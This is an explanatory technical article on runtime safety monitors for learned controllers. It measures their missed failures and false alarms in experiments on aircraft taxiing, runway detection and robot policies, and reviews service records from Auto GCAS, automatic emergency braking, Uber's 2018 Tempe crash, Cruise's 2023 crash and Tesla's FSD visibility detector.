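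Cao and colleagues' test needs no calibration runs. An alarm ends the run, and the developer changes the barrier function or the controller only between runs. This preserves the false-alarm limit, but a retrained controller still needs a barrier function that is valid for it.

The most direct check is to freeze the controller, monitor and fallback, then test them together on new runs. If 59 independent runs contain no violation, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 runs without a violation. The developer doesn't have to account separately for how the monitor changes the runs, but must restart the count after changing any component.

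## Controlled experiments on missed failures and false alarms

The guarantees so far all depend on assumptions, such as an error bound or a limit on how much conditions change. Researchers can also measure a monitor's errors directly by attaching it to a working controller, making the controller fail, and counting how often the monitor is right. Most do this in simulation, where the true state is recorded. The tests on Jackson and colleagues' model car, Krsmanović and colleagues' robot arm and Cao and colleagues' robot policy were of this kind.

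A failure in these experiments may be an aircraft straying from its line, a perception network giving a wrong output, or a robot not finishing its task. Only some of these failures break a safety rule, so missing a failure does not always mean missing a safety violation.

### Taxiing aircraft

Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system, for a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. A neural network takes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline. A controller then steers by that estimate.

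Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, trained a monitor to predict from the operating conditions when this system would fail. They ran 500 simulations in the flight simulator X-Plane, with random times of day, weather and starting positions. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 s and stay there. To give the monitor time to hand over control, they labelled a moment safe if, after a gap of 5 time steps, the aircraft met the requirement in at least 8 of the next 10.

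A learning algorithm then built a decision tree, a series of questions about the conditions, to predict these labels. Torfah and colleagues weighted the errors so that the tree would miss fewer failures but give more false alarms. They did not give the monitor the camera images or the network's output, because the monitor had to check these.

The monitor that took weather, time of day and starting position as inputs raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors. Alarms were much rarer under heavy cloud. But the aircraft still left the runway in many runs, near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where a long stretch of skid marks covered the centreline. Torfah and colleagues then added skid marks to the inputs. The new monitor raised an alarm after 10 time steps on such a stretch, and a stand-in for a human pilot steered the aircraft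 back to the centre.

The paper uses example runs to show that a monitor can learn real causes of failure, but it gives no error rates, so it does not show how many failures the monitor misses. A real aircraft would also need a way to detect skid marks that does not depend on the camera whose output is in doubt.

The skid marks show how easily an experiment can leave out a cause of failure. An earlier study in the same project, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), had included a tyre mark among the conditions to vary, but the researchers dropped it because its effect on TaxiNet was negligible. A long stretch of marks had a large effect, which was discovered because the simulated runway happened to have one.

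A more systematic search can find some of these failures. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) calculated which starting states would lead the aircraft to leave the runway. It traced some failures to the camera's position, which gives a wider view of the runway when the aircraft starts left of the centreline. Another failure came from a runway marking, and the aircraft stayed on the runway when the researchers covered it with a patch. Such a search covers many starting states, but only in scenes that the simulator can render.

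Failure rates from different TaxiNet studies are hard to compare because the studies used different limits on distance from the centreline. Boeing's requirement in the 2020 study was 1.5 m, while *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) used 2 m. An aircraft 2.2 m from the centreline exceeds both of these limits but is within the 2.5 m limit.

*Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Torfah, 2025) later presented monitors that estimate the state from their own sensors' unreliable readings before assessing the risk. This work includes the Markov models with probability ranges.

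### Counting errors in runway detection

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, report the error rates that the taxiing study lacks, for the task of finding the runway in a camera image during landing. They trained a small object-detection network on synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others of 79 runways absent from the training data. They counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box that overlapped too little with the correct one. By this fairly strict standard, 20.2% of the outputs were wrong.

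They then added three monitors, each with a different reason to reject an image:

- The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude fit a normal approach. The test used recorded values, which a real aircraft would get from instruments such as GPS.
- The unfamiliar-input monitor measures four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects values that were extreme in the training data.
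- The model-error monitor compares numbers from the network's last layer with those from correct detections in training.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs let through | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

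*Shares of all test images in Dario and colleagues' experiment.*

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors but needlessly rejected nearly a third of all images. Dario and colleagues consider this too many false alarms for a safety-critical system.

The results look even weaker when compared with random rejection. The unfamiliar-input monitor rejected 19.1% of the images, and the errors it caught made up 4.1% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would catch 19.1% of the errors, or 3.9% of all images. The operating-conditions monitor was also only slightly better than chance, at 4.6% against 4.1%. The model-error monitor did much better, at 4.0% against 2.1%.

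Dario and colleagues treat each image separately. During a real landing the camera takes many images, so the approach can continue after a rejected image if the next one arrives soon enough. The effect on the landing would depend on how many images the monitors reject in a row, which these figures do not measure.

### How many alarms are real

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common failures are. Suppose 1 moment in 10,000 is unsafe, and a monitor detects 99% of the unsafe moments and raises a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones. In a million moments, it detects 99 of the 100 unsafe ones and raises 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 safe ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100.

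In a test where half the moments are unsafe, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. The monitor works just as well in service, but safe moments are so much more common there that even a small false-alarm rate makes most alarms false.

Even if the monitor caught all 100 unsafe moments, only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real, so better detection hardly helps. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Waiting for two alarms in a row would achieve this if errors were independent, and would lower detection only to 98%. But consecutive readings often share a cause of error, such as low sun in the camera, in which case the second alarm adds little evidence.

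It also matters whether a rate refers to a single check or a whole run. A false-alarm rate of 1% per run could be acceptable, but at twenty checks a second, 1% per check means about 720 false alarms an hour, compared with about seven real alarms.

In the runway test, 24% of the images that the three monitors rejected had wrong outputs, partly because the network was wrong so often. If a better network were wrong on only 1 image in 10,000 and the monitors' detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 1 in 8,000 rejected images would have a wrong output.

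Rare failures are also hard to study. If a controller fails in 1 run in 10,000, a test of 80 ordinary runs has less than a 1% chance of including a failure. Researchers therefore choose difficult conditions or cause faults on purpose. This gives them enough failures to compare two monitors, but the measured detection rate applies only to the kinds of failures they knew how to cause.

### The dispute over unfamiliar inputs

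Many monitors for neural networks detect inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs, on the assumption that networks perform worse on them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that monitors should instead detect the network's errors, which are what matter for safety, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

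One of their examples is an image classifier that is correct on 93.7% of its normal test images, and on 80.4% after the researchers brighten them. Suppose a test contains 1,000 images of each kind, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs perfectly separates them, rejecting every brightened image and accepting every normal one. It catches the classifier's 196 errors on the brightened images but misses the 63 on the normal ones, and 804 of its 1,000 alarms are false because the classifier was correct on those images.

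Guérin and colleagues ran tests with two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could calculate how a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would perform. In most of the tests with new kinds of objects, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse on images that were blurred, changed in brightness or deliberately altered to fool the network.

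Even the 7% may be too optimistic for a system in service. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of 10,000 familiar images and on all of 10,000 images of new objects. A detector that flags every image of a new object and no familiar image then misses 600 of 10,600 errors, or just under 6%. With only 100 images of new objects, it misses 600 of 700 errors, or 86%. The detector misses a larger share of errors when unfamiliar inputs are rarer, because more of the errors then occur on familiar ones.

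In a comparison of six existing monitors, the one that best detected unfamiliar images was not always the one that best detected errors. A developer who chooses a monitor by the usual benchmark, which measures detection of unfamiliar images, may therefore choose the wrong one.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many popular detectors cannot reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs, because they depend on features the network learned for another purpose. In one test, they trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then presented it with dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and it represented them in much the same way.

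The metric was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar image higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A common detector based on distances between features reached 0.537, while guessing gives 0.5.

The defenders' best reply comes from tests in which Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, ran their runway monitors on images with added noise, blur, fog or brightness. Under the heaviest noise, 81.6% of the network's outputs were wrong. The model-error monitor accepted wrong outputs on 76.9% of the images, because the noise also disturbed the features it depends on. The unfamiliar-input monitor, which works on the image itself, accepted no wrong outputs because it rejected every image. That is reasonable when about four in five outputs are wrong.

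The same caution was much less useful in the heaviest fog, where the network was still right on about 71% of the images but the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected almost all of them. Dario and colleagues accept this because such conditions are rare. The monitor also failed to react to a medium level of frosted-glass blur. It rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, about the same as without the blur, although the network was now wrong on 38.6% of the blurred images. The monitor was deliberately simple, and a better one might detect the blur.

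Detectors of unfamiliar inputs also have a practical advantage, because they need only examples of normal operation, while a detector that learns to recognise failures needs examples of failures. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, point out that collecting failures is costly and can be dangerous, but they agree that unfamiliarity alone is not enough.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's internal activity contains the features its answer normally depends on. The network can give a confident answer to a valid-looking image even when these features are missing.

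Guérin and colleagues are right to judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it lets through and the correct ones it rejects, and Dario and colleagues do the same. By this measure, the monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs was useful against some kinds of image damage but hardly better than chance on ordinary images.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

The dispute matters for vision-language-action models because users can give them tasks that were not in the training data. A monitor that treated every new task as a failure would prevent the robot from doing anything new. Engineers also cannot easily write a single predicate for success, since "the cup is on the shelf" and "the drawer is open" require different checks. Researchers therefore train general failure detectors.

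*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that uses the robot model's internal features. At each step, a small network turns the features from the last layer into a score, and a high score means the robot is probably failing. The researchers trained the detector on successful and failed runs of several tasks, then tested it on tasks that were not in the training data.

Across four combinations of robot model and simulated tasks, *SAFE* had an average AUC of 0.78 on new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Here, the AUC is the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, so the detector ranked 22% of such pairs the wrong way round. In two of the four combinations, methods that compare several possible actions did better than *SAFE* on new tasks. But these methods require the model to generate extra actions, and one model took 2.2 times as long to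 generate ten actions as to generate one. The *SAFE* detector added less than 1 ms.

Performance dropped much more for some detectors than for others when they moved from known to new tasks. In one set of simulations, a method based on distances from earlier successes and failures had an AUC of 0.88 on known tasks and 0.53 on new ones, close to guessing. One version of the *SAFE* detector fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. This supports the critics of unfamiliar-input detection, because distance from recorded features no longer indicated failure once the task changed.

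*SAFE* also reports tests on a real robot arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks. Its detector again had the highest AUC. In two of the failed runs it shows, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip. Such an alarm can save time, but it would be too late to prevent an injury.

*SAFE* uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that limits the share of successful runs that raise an alarm. It calibrates the threshold on known tasks, so the guarantee does not cover the new tasks the detector was designed for.

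*SAFE* also labels every step of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot worked normally until the last few seconds. *FailureSpot* (2026) argues that such labels blur the difference between normal and failing behaviour, and instead trains and tests its detector on individual moments. Testing on individual moments is more relevant to a runtime monitor, because the fallback controller needs an alarm before the danger, not just a correct classification of the whole run.

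Seligmann and colleagues combine two signals that require no failure data. One measures how far the model's internal features are from those in its training data. The other measures how much the robot's plan changes between predictions. These models usually predict a series of movements, and the robot carries out the first part before the model predicts again. If a model plans 30 arm positions and the robot carries out 10 before the next plan, the last 20 positions of the old plan should roughly match the first 20 of the new one. The difference is large when the robot keeps changing its plan.

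The consistency check divides this difference by how far the arm is moving, because an error of 1 cm matters more in a slow, precise movement. It also averages over time to reduce false alarms, since a single change of plan is often harmless. This averaging delays warnings because each new comparison has a weight of only 10%. After a sudden and lasting change, the score takes about seven predictions to get halfway to its new level.

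The experiments tested the detectors on six real tasks with two robot models, using about 80 runs for each. The main measure summarises precision, the share of alarms that are real, across all detection rates, and its best value is 1.

| Task and robot model | Consistency | Unfamiliar features | Either signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
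| Cups, X-VLA | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

*Some of Seligmann and colleagues' results on real robots.*

Neither signal was best on every task. Raising an alarm when either signal exceeded its threshold was more dependable, but it did worse than consistency alone on two of these tasks because it raised the false alarms of both signals.

Precision depends on how often the robot fails, so these numbers would change in service. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failed runs and raises an alarm in 10% of successful ones. If half the runs fail, 90% of its alarms are real. If 2% fail, the figure drops to 16%.

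Both experiments scored complete runs, without stopping the robot at an alarm. They can rank detectors fairly because every detector was tested on the same runs, but they do not show whether stopping would have prevented harm or how many tasks the robot would still have finished. Task failure also differs from unsafe behavior, since a robot can fail safely by freezing in front of an empty table, or hit someone while successfully putting a cup on the shelf.

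### Repairing a controller from its violations

Cao and colleagues' robot test showed that stopping a failing robot does not complete its task. Developers can also use the monitor's alarms to improve the controller.

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, tested a runtime monitor on a simulated delivery drone that flies among 1,024 others. The "certificate" in the title is a learned barrier function, here negative for unsafe states. The monitor and the controller receive the exact states of the eight nearest drones from the simulator, so the experiment has no sensor error.

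The study monitored 1,000 runs, collected the states that triggered a warning, and used them to retrain the controller and the barrier function. It also compared three monitors. A simple monitor warns only when the drone is already in an unsafe state. A barrier monitor also warns when the barrier function violates one of its conditions, which can happen earlier. A predictive monitor estimates how soon either event could happen, given the drone's maximum acceleration.

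| Controller | Share of time in safe states |
|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.99% |
| Repaired with the simple monitor | 96.61% |
| Repaired with the barrier monitor | 99.13% |
| Repaired with the predictive monitor | 98.67% to 99.09% |

*Averages over 50 new runs in Yu and colleagues' drone test. The range covers three settings of the predictive monitor.*

In a two-minute run, this reduces the time in unsafe states from about seven seconds to one. The simple monitor supplied more examples than the barrier monitor (878 against 548) but led to a smaller improvement, likely because its examples came too late. After two drones have collided, the controller needs to learn what it should have done a few seconds earlier.

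Yu and colleagues state that the method gives no guarantee and that a repaired controller could be worse than the original, though they never observed this. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

The repaired barrier function would also need separate tests before being used as a runtime monitor. With the barrier monitor's repair, the function was zero or positive 100.00% of the time, although the drone was in an unsafe state 0.87% of the time. A monitor that checked only the function's sign would therefore have missed practically every unsafe moment. The condition on how fast the function may fall might have given some warning, but it was violated about 9% of the time, more than ten times as often as the drone was unsafe. A fallback controller that took over at each violation would interrupt many flights that were going well.

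## Records from systems in service

Researchers chose the failures in the experiments, but a monitor in service has to handle whatever failures occur. A few systems in service have public records detailed enough to compare with the theory. Most of them use simpler checks than the monitors described so far, but they also have to infer the true state from imperfect readings.

### Fighter aircraft and the ground

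The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16s in September 2014. The predicate is that a roll and 5g pull-up started now would still clear the mapped terrain. The reading is the jet's position and motion reported by the navigation system, and the true state is its actual position and motion. If the predicate fails, the system flies the manoeuvre. According to Defence Blog, it needs no action from the pilot, who can override it.

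To avoid nuisance alarms, the system waits until the manoeuvre would only just succeed. An Air Force programme manager told Air Force Magazine that it acted "at the very last possible second" in the first save, during a steep strafing attack. A pilot who is awake and paying attention will normally have pulled up before then.

The monitor can wait this long because uncertainty about the terrain takes up little of the available time. Suppose a jet dives at 60° and 200 m/s. Ignoring the roll, a pull-up at about 4g net of gravity loses roughly 510 m of height. If the map and the navigation system together may be wrong by 50 m, the monitor has to start the pull-up 50 m higher, which is only 0.3 s earlier because the jet is sinking at 173 m/s. The same 50 m matters much more when a pilot flies level just above a ridge, where it could trigger a pull-up on a safe flight path.

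The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that Auto GCAS, which the laboratory developed, has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

In some of these cases, there is little doubt that the system saved the pilot. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high g-forces before the system recovered his jet. Popular Science reports two similar cases over Nevada, in which the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to finish the recovery.

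AFRL also states that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 deaths and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Confirming the 98% figure requires knowing how many equipped jets still hit the ground, in addition to the number of saves. Even 12 saves in 12 emergencies would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above about 78%.

### Why terrain is the easier case

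Terrain is easier to avoid than other aircraft because it is fixed and mapped. The monitor does not have to recognise it, predict its movement or see it through cloud, and climbing is almost always the right response. Another aircraft is not on the map and may turn towards the jet. When Auto GCAS had already saved ten aircraft, AFRL still described a system combining ground and air collision avoidance as "near transition".

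Auto GCAS also overrides a human pilot, not a learned controller. Pilots hit the ground because they black out, become disoriented or fixate on a target. These problems don't affect the navigation system or the terrain map, so the pilot and the monitor rarely fail for the same reason. In a self-driving car, the controller and its safety check often depend on the same perception software.

Human pilots rarely fly near the boundary of the recoverable states without meaning to. A learned controller that constantly flew there would give the monitor many more chances to be wrong, and the F-16's record would be little help in estimating how often it was.

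### Emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking has a far larger record. Its predicate is roughly that no collision is imminent, and its fallback is hard braking. Its readings come from radar, cameras or both.

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without such systems in *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (2017). Cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often. Her later study, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but no clear benefit on dark roads without street lights. Researchers can't identify the individual crashes that the brakes prevented and can only estimate the reduction by comparing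 large groups of cars.

The same systems sometimes brake when there is nothing to avoid. In 2024 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, stepped up an investigation of Honda's Collision Mitigation Braking System after 1,294 owners of CR-Vs and Accords complained. With duplicates removed, the complaints and Honda's records included allegations of 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. At least 46 of those injury incidents therefore involved no crash, which suggests that the braking itself can hurt people.

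Complaints had reached 1,397 by July 2024, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024). In the letter, NHTSA defines the alleged defect as emergency braking "with no imminent collision hazard present", meaning a false alarm, and asks Honda for the system's required false-positive rate and how the system handles false targets. A second investigation, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles.

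Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system's limits, while many owners said dealers had called the braking normal. Owners also sued, and Carscoops reports that they lost. Honda said in a statement printed by the Miami Herald (2026) that the allegations "did not reflect the common real-world performance" of the system. That could be true even if every complaint is accurate, because false alarms that are rare for each driver can still produce thousands of reports across a large fleet. Almost every moment of driving is safe, so there are many chances for a false alarm.

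A separate investigation of Tesla shows how much the harm depends on the strength of the response. Drivers reported "phantom braking", in which cars slowed without reason while cruise control or Tesla's driving software was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 25,900 affected vehicles out of 695,000, or nearly 4%, and no crashes. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph over 1 to 3 s, often on a sunny road with shadows, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

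A car that loses 15 mph evenly over 2 s drops back 6.7 m towards a follower who does not react in that time. At motorway speeds the gap is usually longer than that, unless the follower is driving too close. Some of the data were consistent with a link to Tesla's move in 2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. New reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, after software updates in early 2022. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action, citing the low demonstrated hazard, but stated that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

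### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a second-by-second account of what the software did.

The sensors worked, and radar detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact, when the car was about 110 m away. The predicate required that no object's predicted path cross the car's planned path, but the system predicted her path incorrectly.

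The software classified each object and used its class and earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Over about four seconds, the woman's class switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". After most of these changes, the software treated her as stationary, and it always treated objects in the class "other" that way. When "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

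The laser scanner had recorded a series of positions that showed the woman crossing the road, but the software discarded them, so the problem was not that the sensors couldn't distinguish two states. Even a crude monitor that ignored classes and extended each object's recent movement in a straight line might have raised an alarm in time.

The braking rules then made the situation worse. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, it declared an emergency and delayed braking for one second. During that second, it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it had added the delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

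By definition, an emergency already required more braking than the software was allowed to use. After the one-second delay it would require even more, unless the obstacle had moved, the software had found a way around it or the alarm had been false. In a real emergency, the permitted braking was therefore unlikely to be enough after the delay. If it was not enough, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to reduce the impact.

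| Time before impact | What the software concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Kept its speed of 44 mph |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle, standing still | Kept its speed |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, in the car's path | Began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | Collision still ahead | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

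*Selected moments from the NTSB's reconstruction.*

A rough estimate from the speeds in the reconstruction puts the car about 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 s before the collision. It needed about 42 m to stop within its two braking limits, so a correct prediction at that moment would have let it stop in time without emergency braking.

At 1.2 s before impact, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian. The Tempe police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 m if the brakes had acted at once. With a delay of 0.3 s, it would have hit her at about 19 mph instead of 39 mph. Whether a state is recoverable depends on the fallback, and this fallback braked much less hard than the car could.

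The operator was the last fallback. She was looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television programme. The software gave no alert when the delay began and alerted her only 0.2 s before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

The car also had an emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies feared that the two sets of radar would interfere with each other, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two sources of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these numbers are probably too favourable, but they suggest that a simple, separate check could have helped. Uber later changed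 its software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes and uses the maximum permitted braking to make a crash less severe.

### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong kind of collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but still hit her before stopping. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

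Cruise explained the cause in its recall report of November 2023. After a collision, the software determined whether the car should stay where it was or clear the road. The predicate was, in effect, that moving was safe, and it depended on the type of collision. The software classified the impact as a side collision, for which the planned response was to pull out of traffic. In fact, the car had hit a person frontally, and that person was now under it.

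Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions, since a car that blocks a lane can cause another crash. It was disastrous here because the software based that choice on the same mistaken interpretation that had made a fallback necessary. Cruise changed the software of 950 cars so that they would stay put after such a collision. That lowers the risk from pulling over, but a car that stops in fast traffic is also a hazard.

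### Cameras that do not register their own blindness

Tesla sells its driving software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The software uses only cameras to sense the road, and a human driver has to supervise it. A separate program, the degradation detection system, is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. This program is a runtime monitor that checks a predicate about the sensors themselves.

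It makes sense to monitor whether camera images are usable. If glare hides a stopped car, the image may contain nothing that distinguishes it from an empty road in the same glare, in which case no program could detect the car from it. The glare can still be visible, though, so a monitor may be able to establish that the cameras cannot show whether the road is clear.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system's check for degraded camera visibility may have failed. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare or dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes, and in each of those the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In effect, the system treated its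 cameras as working when they could not see the road properly, and the fallback was a driver who had little or no warning.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA moved the case to its next stage, an Engineering Analysis, on 18 March 2026. The opening document (NHTSA, 2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

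NHTSA's questions to the company in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) concern much the same issues as the experiments on failure detectors. In the letter, dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks for the detector's true and false positives and negatives, its alarm threshold, and the number of training images with fog, glare or dust. NHTSA thus treats the detector as a trained classifier, so one learned component is monitoring another, and both depend on the same cameras. NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction and then to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise.

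NHTSA also asks which updates Tesla made to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and whether those updates made the system miss more cases of real poor visibility. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert reduces the annoyance of false alarms but also helps drivers less when the warning is correct. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

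### When the fallback is not safe

| System | Predicate | Reading or interpretation | True state | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS, successful saves | The recovery path clears the ground | Steep dive towards mapped terrain | The same | Roll upright and pull up |
| Honda emergency braking, as alleged | No collision is imminent | Obstacle ahead | Clear road | Brake hard |
| Uber, 2018 | No object will cross the car's path | Object standing still or moving along the next lane | Pedestrian crossing the road | Wait one second, then alert the operator and slow gradually |
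| Cruise, 2023 | The car can move safely after the collision | Impact from the side | Pedestrian under the car | Pull over |
| Tesla FSD, as alleged | The cameras see well enough | No degradation | Glare, fog or dust | Warn the driver |

The F-16's fallback, a pull-up, is safe in nearly every state that could trigger it, because even a needless pull-up takes the jet away from the ground. None of the road systems has a comparably safe fallback. Braking can cause a rear-end collision, stopping can block traffic, moving can drag someone, and a warning is useless without time to act on it. For a car, the choice of fallback depends on perception and needs its own safety argument.

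Both Auto GCAS and Uber's software delayed their response to avoid false alarms. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment at which the recovery manoeuvre can still succeed, but Uber's delay began when the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision. A designer who wants fewer false alarms can delay the response until the system reaches the edge of the recoverable region, but any further delay gives up the safety guarantee.

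The F-16's monitor takes over from a pilot who may be unconscious, whereas Uber's and Tesla's designs handed control to a person who was supposed to be paying attention, with very little time left to act. In Simplex terms, that person is the fallback controller. Nobody has verified that an average driver can take over within a second, and the Uber operator's behaviour suggests that people have reasons to stop watching a system that usually works.

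### Crashes without a denominator

These records show that certain failures happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often. Investigators open a file because something went wrong, so the many correct decisions the same monitor made never appear in it.

The records often omit the distance driven too. Nine crashes in poor visibility would be alarming over a million miles of fog and glare but might be unremarkable over a billion. NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help but would not show how many of those miles had poor visibility. Mileage is better documented in the Uber case. The NTSB reported that the company's test fleet had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Human driving results in about one death per 100 million miles, so half a million miles without one is almost no evidence about the risk of fatal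 crashes, even if a developer might have considered the route well tested.

Complaint counts also reflect publicity. Complaints to NHTSA about phantom braking rose from 99 to 314 in the first weeks of 2022, and the agency notes that they coincided with events such as a recall, press reports and the opening of its own investigation. Counts can also be too low because some drivers don't report problems.

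Operators supply much of the evidence, and their reports can be incomplete. The US regulator, NHTSA, fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024 because its first reports of a crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes some may have gone unreported as a result.

One well-documented failure can refute a design assumption, even after many miles without incident. The Tempe crash showed that a change in an object's classification can harm the prediction of its motion, which justified the repair without an estimate of how often this happens.

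### What the rules ask for

Some rules already address these failures. As issued in 2024, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, requires the system to monitor itself continuously for malfunctions, including those caused only by an obstructed sensor, and to inform the driver of them. It also limits false braking in two track tests, one over a steel plate and one between two parked cars. Neither test includes the shadows that Tesla drivers described.

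Many countries outside the United States apply UN Regulation 157 to automated lane keeping. It requires these systems to have a strategy for detecting conditions that shorten their sensors' range and for compensating, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver.

The standards body ASTM International publishes F3269, a practice for using a runtime monitor and a recovery function to bound the behavior of a complex function in an aircraft. It follows the same reasoning as Simplex, so it depends just as much on the recovery function being safe when the monitor calls it.
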